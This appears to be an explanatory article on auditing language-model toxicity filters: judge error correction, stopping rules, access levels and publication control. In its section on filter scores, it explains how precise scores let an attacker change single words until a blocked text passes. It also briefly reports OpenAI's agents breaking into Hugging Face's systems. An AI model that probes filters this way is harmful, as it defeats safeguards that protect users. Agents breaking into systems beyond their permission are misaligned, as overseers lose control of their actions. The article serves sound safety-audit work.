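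Even at a temperature of 0, between 5% and 12% of requests still got different verdicts across seeds, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and to the judge's inconsistency. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found a failure rate of about 5.5% at a temperature of 0.

These figures may overstate the instability for toxicity. By far the most unstable requests in Larsen's test were about copyrighted text, where complying isn't obviously harmful. Requests with plainly alarming words got slightly steadier verdicts.

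### Was the filter even on?

When a filter isn't running, as with Gemini's defaults or during an Azure outage, its silence has no value as evidence. An auditor who can't see the settings can still estimate how likely it is that a filter is running from the severe texts that get through. If the auditor starts with even odds that a filter is running, and a running filter would catch 60% of severe texts, the chance that no filter is running rises to 71% after one severe text passes and to 99% after five independent ones.

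An auditor can't conclude that a filter is off because it passed five toxic texts from one chain. Each text is a rewrite of the last, so a filter that misses one will probably miss the next for the same reason. In the PaLM 2 audit, the filter was certainly on, since it blocked thousands of runs, but it still passed several calls for killing in a row.

### When the judge is wrong

An auditor with hundreds of thousands of texts will use a classifier or a language model as the judge, and the judge's errors go straight into the results. In the earlier example, 160 of the 730 texts that passed were severe. A judge that catches 80% of severe texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 128 + 57 = 185 texts, or 25.3% instead of 21.9%. If the auditor knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

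true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.253 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 21.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this type of correction and adds a confidence interval.

The correction for judge errors becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. If a judge flags 55% of severe texts and 45% of harmless ones, the denominator is the difference between those rates, 0.10, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this case.

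False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found for content moderation. If one text in 1,000 is severe and the judge flags 1% of harmless texts, the measured rate will be about eleven times the true one. The same paper cautions that error rates from a convenient test set may not hold for the texts that matter. The judges in the MLCommons benchmark had the same problem.

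Misses matter more when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service-style transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a toxicity judge caught a fifth of severe texts and flagged none of 300 chains, each with at most one severe text, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, compared with 1% for a judge that missed nothing. Unless someone has measured the judge against human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

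A single false alarm can make the count of texts after the first severe one start too early. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of mild texts and its errors are independent, 23% of chains like chain A would appear to contain a severe text although none does. Human raters can prevent this without reading everything, by checking the text that the judge marked as the first severe one and the texts just before it.

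### How to read each result

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | That text was probably severe, if severe texts are common and false alarms rare | How much severe text the filter misses | Have raters read the texts that passed |
| Block on the first request | Something in the exchange triggered the filter | Whether it reacted to the instruction, the group's name or the answer | Send the same instruction with harmless text, then with another group |
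| Long chain that ends in a block | The system complied many times | Whether the texts were severe or stayed mild | Count the texts returned from the first severe one onwards |
| Chain that ends in repeated text | The model stopped producing new text | Whether the filter would ever have acted | Record loops separately and continue from a different text |
| Severe text with no block | The guardrails failed for this text | Whether a filter misjudged it or was off | Confirm the settings and send a text that the filter is known to block |
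| No severe text in 300 independent chains | A failure rate of at most about 1% for this kind of chain | Rarer failures, other attacks and other languages | Run the same chains on a system known to fail, then vary the attack |
| Different results for the same request | The outcome depends partly on chance | Whether the system or the judge changed | Repeat the request, and have the judge score one saved answer several times |
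| No failures according to an automated judge | Very little without the judge's miss rate | The true failure rate | Have people label a random sample of the texts that the judge passed |
| More blocks for one group than another | The whole system treated the two sets of requests differently | Whether the filter is biased or the model wrote worse text about one group | Swap the group names in finished texts and score both versions |

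## How should such an audit be run, and what access does it need?

Most of these ambiguities can't be resolved afterwards if the test didn't record the right things, so an auditor needs a plan before sending the first request.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

The audit plan should start with a requirement that the system can pass or fail. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models, recommends that developers turn their usage policies into such requirements and state what kind of attacker they have in mind. A rule against generating hate speech might become "Within ten requests, the system must not return a text that calls for violence against a group to a user who openly asks for one." Without a requirement this specific, the auditor and the provider can later disagree about whether a mild insult in the seventh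 answer was a failure.

The auditor also has to decide when to stop. Suppose that 1% of chains reach severe text, and an auditor keeps starting new chains until one does. If this takes 20 chains, the auditor reports a failure rate of one in 20. Early failures produce very high estimates, so the average estimate is too high. For a true rate p, it is

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.01, this gives 4.7%, more than four times the true rate. An auditor who decides on 300 chains beforehand and runs all 300 avoids the problem.

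The audit also needs limits on turns and retries. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends choosing the number of attempts in advance and reporting results for several attempt counts, since a single attempt shows little about a persistent user. It compares ten models and lists a publicly reported 100-attempt result for only two. It also recommends that reports on multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker could see hidden safety signals, whether the tester reset the conversation between trials, and whether one harmful answer counted as success.

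The auditor can end a chain at the first block or allow, say, three retries. Ending at the first block measures a single attempt, while allowing retries is closer to what a determined user would do. Either rule works if the auditor chooses it before seeing the results.

### One chain, several thresholds

An auditor can test several thresholds by running the chain once with blocking turned off and ratings left on, then working out where each threshold would have stopped it. This works for the PaLM 2 procedure because each request contained only the latest text, so a stricter threshold would have ended the same chain sooner.

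In this invented chain, the limit is seven requests, and a text is severe if human raters give it 6 or more out of 10:

| Request | Filter's highest rating | Human severity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | negligible | 1 |
| 2 | low | 3 |
| 3 | low | 6 |
| 4 | medium | 7 |
| 5 | medium | 8 |
| 6 | high | 9 |
| 7 | high | 9 |

The same seven texts give a result for every setting:

| What the filter blocks | Depth | Severe texts returned |
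|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 |
| Medium and above | 3 | 1 |
| Low and above | 1 | 0 |

This approach would also have filled the biggest gap in the PaLM 2 audit. Khorramrouz and colleagues used a setting that blocked texts rated "high", so they never saw those texts. With Google's "block none" setting, they could have read most of them and checked how many deserved the rating.

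The auditor still needs to do some live runs with the provider's default setting, because documentation can be wrong or contradict itself, as Google's did. Those runs show what most customers get, while runs at the loosest setting show what someone looking for abuse could get. If a service doesn't offer ratings without blocking, the auditor has to run each setting separately.

### Harmless chains

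Alongside the toxic chains, the auditor should run harmless chains of the same length. One kind starts with the same sentences about groups but asks for a more cheerful or more formal version each time. If the filter blocks a cheerful sentence about an ethnic group, it may be reacting to the group's name. Another kind uses alarming words innocently, for example by asking which of two mushrooms is more toxic.

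The crude rule that blocks the phrase "more toxic" would fail the mushroom test. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly say any report on a defense should show how often it refuses acceptable requests and how useful the system remains.

### Saving more than the text

For every request, the auditor should save the complete response, including the status code, the stop reason, any ratings or filter errors, and the name of the model that answered. The auditor should then record one ending for each chain, such as a blocked request, a blocked answer, a refusal, a loop or the turn limit. If the records contain only "no toxic text", nobody can later tell whether the cause was a good filter, a well-trained model or an outage.

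Hosted services also change while people are testing them. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the model weights, system prompts, filters, tools and routing rules (which decide which model gets a request) can all change under the same product name. They recommend logging the access date, the model identifier, the sampling settings and whatever is known about the safety layers. A paper's publication date can't stand in for the access date, because the tests may have been run months earlier.

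An auditor can detect some changes to the filter by sending it the same hundred saved texts every day. If their ratings change, the filter has probably changed, and the auditor should analyze the chains from before and after the change separately. Repeated runs should also take place on different days, so that unusual conditions on one day don't affect all of them.

Once a provider replaces or withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the audit. Other researchers can still check the scoring if the auditor keeps the texts, ratings, rater instructions and labels in a restricted archive. It also helps to run the same chains on an open model with a downloadable filter, and to keep fixed copies of both. If someone reruns that part years later and gets the same results, the test procedure is less likely to explain a difference between the old commercial product and a new one.

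### The people who read the outputs

At least two people should score each text without knowing the filter's rating, the provider or the text's place in the chain. A rater who knows that a text is the ninth of ten will expect it to be bad. The auditor should mix in harmless texts and report how often the raters disagreed.

Auditors have to read some of the worst text a language model can write. Khorramrouz and colleagues put a content warning at the top of their paper.

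Random sampling can reduce the reading enormously. To estimate the share of severe texts to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the raters need at most

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

texts, drawn at random from different chains. This number hardly depends on whether the audit produced 10,000 texts or 400,000. With two raters per text, it makes 768 readings, or 64 each for a team of twelve. Precision of 2 points would require 2,401 texts, more than six times as many, so the auditor should ask whether the extra precision would change any decision.

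Raters should know what they will be reading before they agree to it. They need short shifts, access to counseling, and the right to skip a text or quit without losing pay for work they have done. Raters from the group that a text abuses may notice things that others miss, but giving them all such texts would leave them with the most upsetting part of the work. Each of them should get only a small share of these texts, and only if they want to read them.

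### Testing again after a fix

If the provider gets every chain from the audit, it can make those particular chains fail without improving much else. The auditor can guard against this by writing two similar sets of chains at the start, testing both, and sharing only one. The invented results below show why all the comparisons matter:

| Result | Before the fix | After a narrow fix | After a broad fix | After a blunt fix |
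|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chains that reach severe text | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Held-back chains that reach severe text | 60% | 50% | 8% | 5% |
| Harmless chains blocked | 2% | 2% | 3% | 30% |

An auditor with only the shared chains could not tell the three fixes apart. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend attacking the repaired system with methods adapted to the new defense, because real attackers will adapt too.

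Even without a fix, the AI Security Institute advises regular retesting, since people keep finding new jailbreaks.

### What each kind of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the system's inner workings, and white-box access exposes all of them and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers background material such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

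These labels are hard to apply to filters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts a classifier's responses as grey-box access. Logs are grey-box in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) but outside-the-box in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could see:

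| Access | What the auditor can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use only | Whether severe text reaches users, and after how many requests | Often, which layer acted and what it withheld |
| Filter scores | Whether the filter badly misjudged a text or narrowly let it through, and what other thresholds would do | Whether the blocked texts were severe |
| Blocked texts | How often the filter was wrong in these chains, in both directions | How it performs in ordinary traffic |
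| Internal logs | Which layer acted, whether the filter was running, and how common such requests are | Whether safety training changed more than the start of an answer |
| Model weights | How likely the model finds toxic text at each word, and how easily further training removes its refusals | How the deployed product behaves with its filters |

An auditor can prove that guardrails failed with public access alone. If a chatbot returns a call for mass killing, the reply is enough to show the failure without the logs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues object that an auditor with only this access can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Both points hold for toxicity. An auditor who wants to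 know which guardrail failed, or how often it fails, usually needs more than public access.

Reading a small sample of blocked texts can greatly narrow the estimate of the miss rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 texts, the miss rate could be anywhere from 37% to 100% because the auditor couldn't read the 270 blocked texts. Suppose the provider lets the auditor read 50 of them, chosen at random, and about 89% are severe. This suggests that the filter blocked roughly 240 severe texts, give or take 21, and let 160 through, which puts the miss rate between 38% and 42%.

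More public requests couldn't achieve this, because the filter would withhold those texts too. This limits how far the argument in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* applies here. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) suggest that auditors who can't get deeper access might negotiate for more queries or computing power instead. To test this, they trained small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors and varied what each had to work with.

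When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than a view inside the model. But when a developer might have secretly swapped in the model's response to a different input, access to the model's internals was decisive. (The audited models in both tasks were small classifiers built for the study.)

Counting how often severe text reaches users is similar to the group comparison, so extra queries may well be a fair substitute there, but they can't replace the blocked texts.

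A provider could also swap responses in its logs, handing over milder texts than the ones it blocked. The auditor, not the provider, should therefore choose the sample. The provider could attach a digital fingerprint of the withheld text to each block, so that the auditor can later check that the text it receives is the one that was blocked.

Companies worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run tests on a model without copying it, secure rooms at the company, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They compare on-site work to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts, though reading 50 blocked insults in a secure room is a much smaller task.

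### Should a filter reveal its scores?

Detailed ratings made the PaLM 2 audit informative, but they can also show an attacker how close an attempt came. Suppose a blocked text contains ten word choices and will pass only if the attacker changes three particular ones. If the filter returns a precise score, the attacker can change one word at a time, see which three changes lower the score, and get through on the eleventh try. If the filter returns only "blocked", every single-word change gives the same result. Even an attacker who knows that three words matter would then have 120 combinations to try and need about 60 attempts on average.

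Real filters are messier, and attackers can practice on a downloadable guard model. Microsoft and OpenAI already give developers severity labels or moderation scores. Hiding the scores therefore slows attackers without stopping them, and it hides serious mistakes from everyone else. Outsiders were able to discover that PaLM 2's filter underrated calls for mass killing only because Google showed the ratings.

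Coarse ratings are a reasonable compromise. PaLM 2's four levels exposed that mistake but would have given the attacker in the example little help, because a small improvement in the score usually leaves the level unchanged. A provider could show every customer the layer, category and level, and reserve exact scores and blocked texts for approved auditors.

Maple and colleagues made a similar compromise with the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. They publish each model's overall grade and resilience gap, but pool the results for each type of harm across all eight models. They publish the scoring rules and the judges' error rates, but withhold the exact attacks, the transformed prompts and the code. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. By the time of publication, one member organization had reviewed how the attacks were implemented.

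The secrecy is meant to keep people from using the attacks to misuse models, and to keep developers from training their models to resist those exact prompts without making them safer in general. It also prevents the public from seeing which of the eight models wrote the most hateful text. Withholding that result is reasonable for now, because the judges made errors and there were few prompts. Maple and colleagues plan to publish results for each model by type of harm once they can give proper margins of error.

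### Who controls the audit

Access to restricted information is useful only if the people who have it can report what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

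In November, OpenAI announced four outside assessors for its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and will choose which employees it may interview. (Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

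Control over publication is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators in early October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information without seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

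The contract for a toxicity audit should guarantee that the auditor can publish the failure rates, the test conditions and the access they had, and mark every redaction. The provider can reasonably ask to keep the prompts and the filter's exact scores private. If it can also remove the miss rate, the audit is of little use to anyone outside the company.

An auditor can't count on the law for better terms. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger that duty, so hateful text from a chatbot presumably wouldn't either. New York City's mandatory bias audits apply to automated hiring tools. The draft EU AI Act that Casper and colleagues described in early 2024 provided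 for external oversight of several high-risk uses, so coverage depended on a system's purpose, not on how abusive its text was.

The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent reviews. But it doesn't clearly explain how to carry them out, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies. Developers currently decide what access outsiders get, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, so an auditor needs a company's permission to read the texts it blocked.
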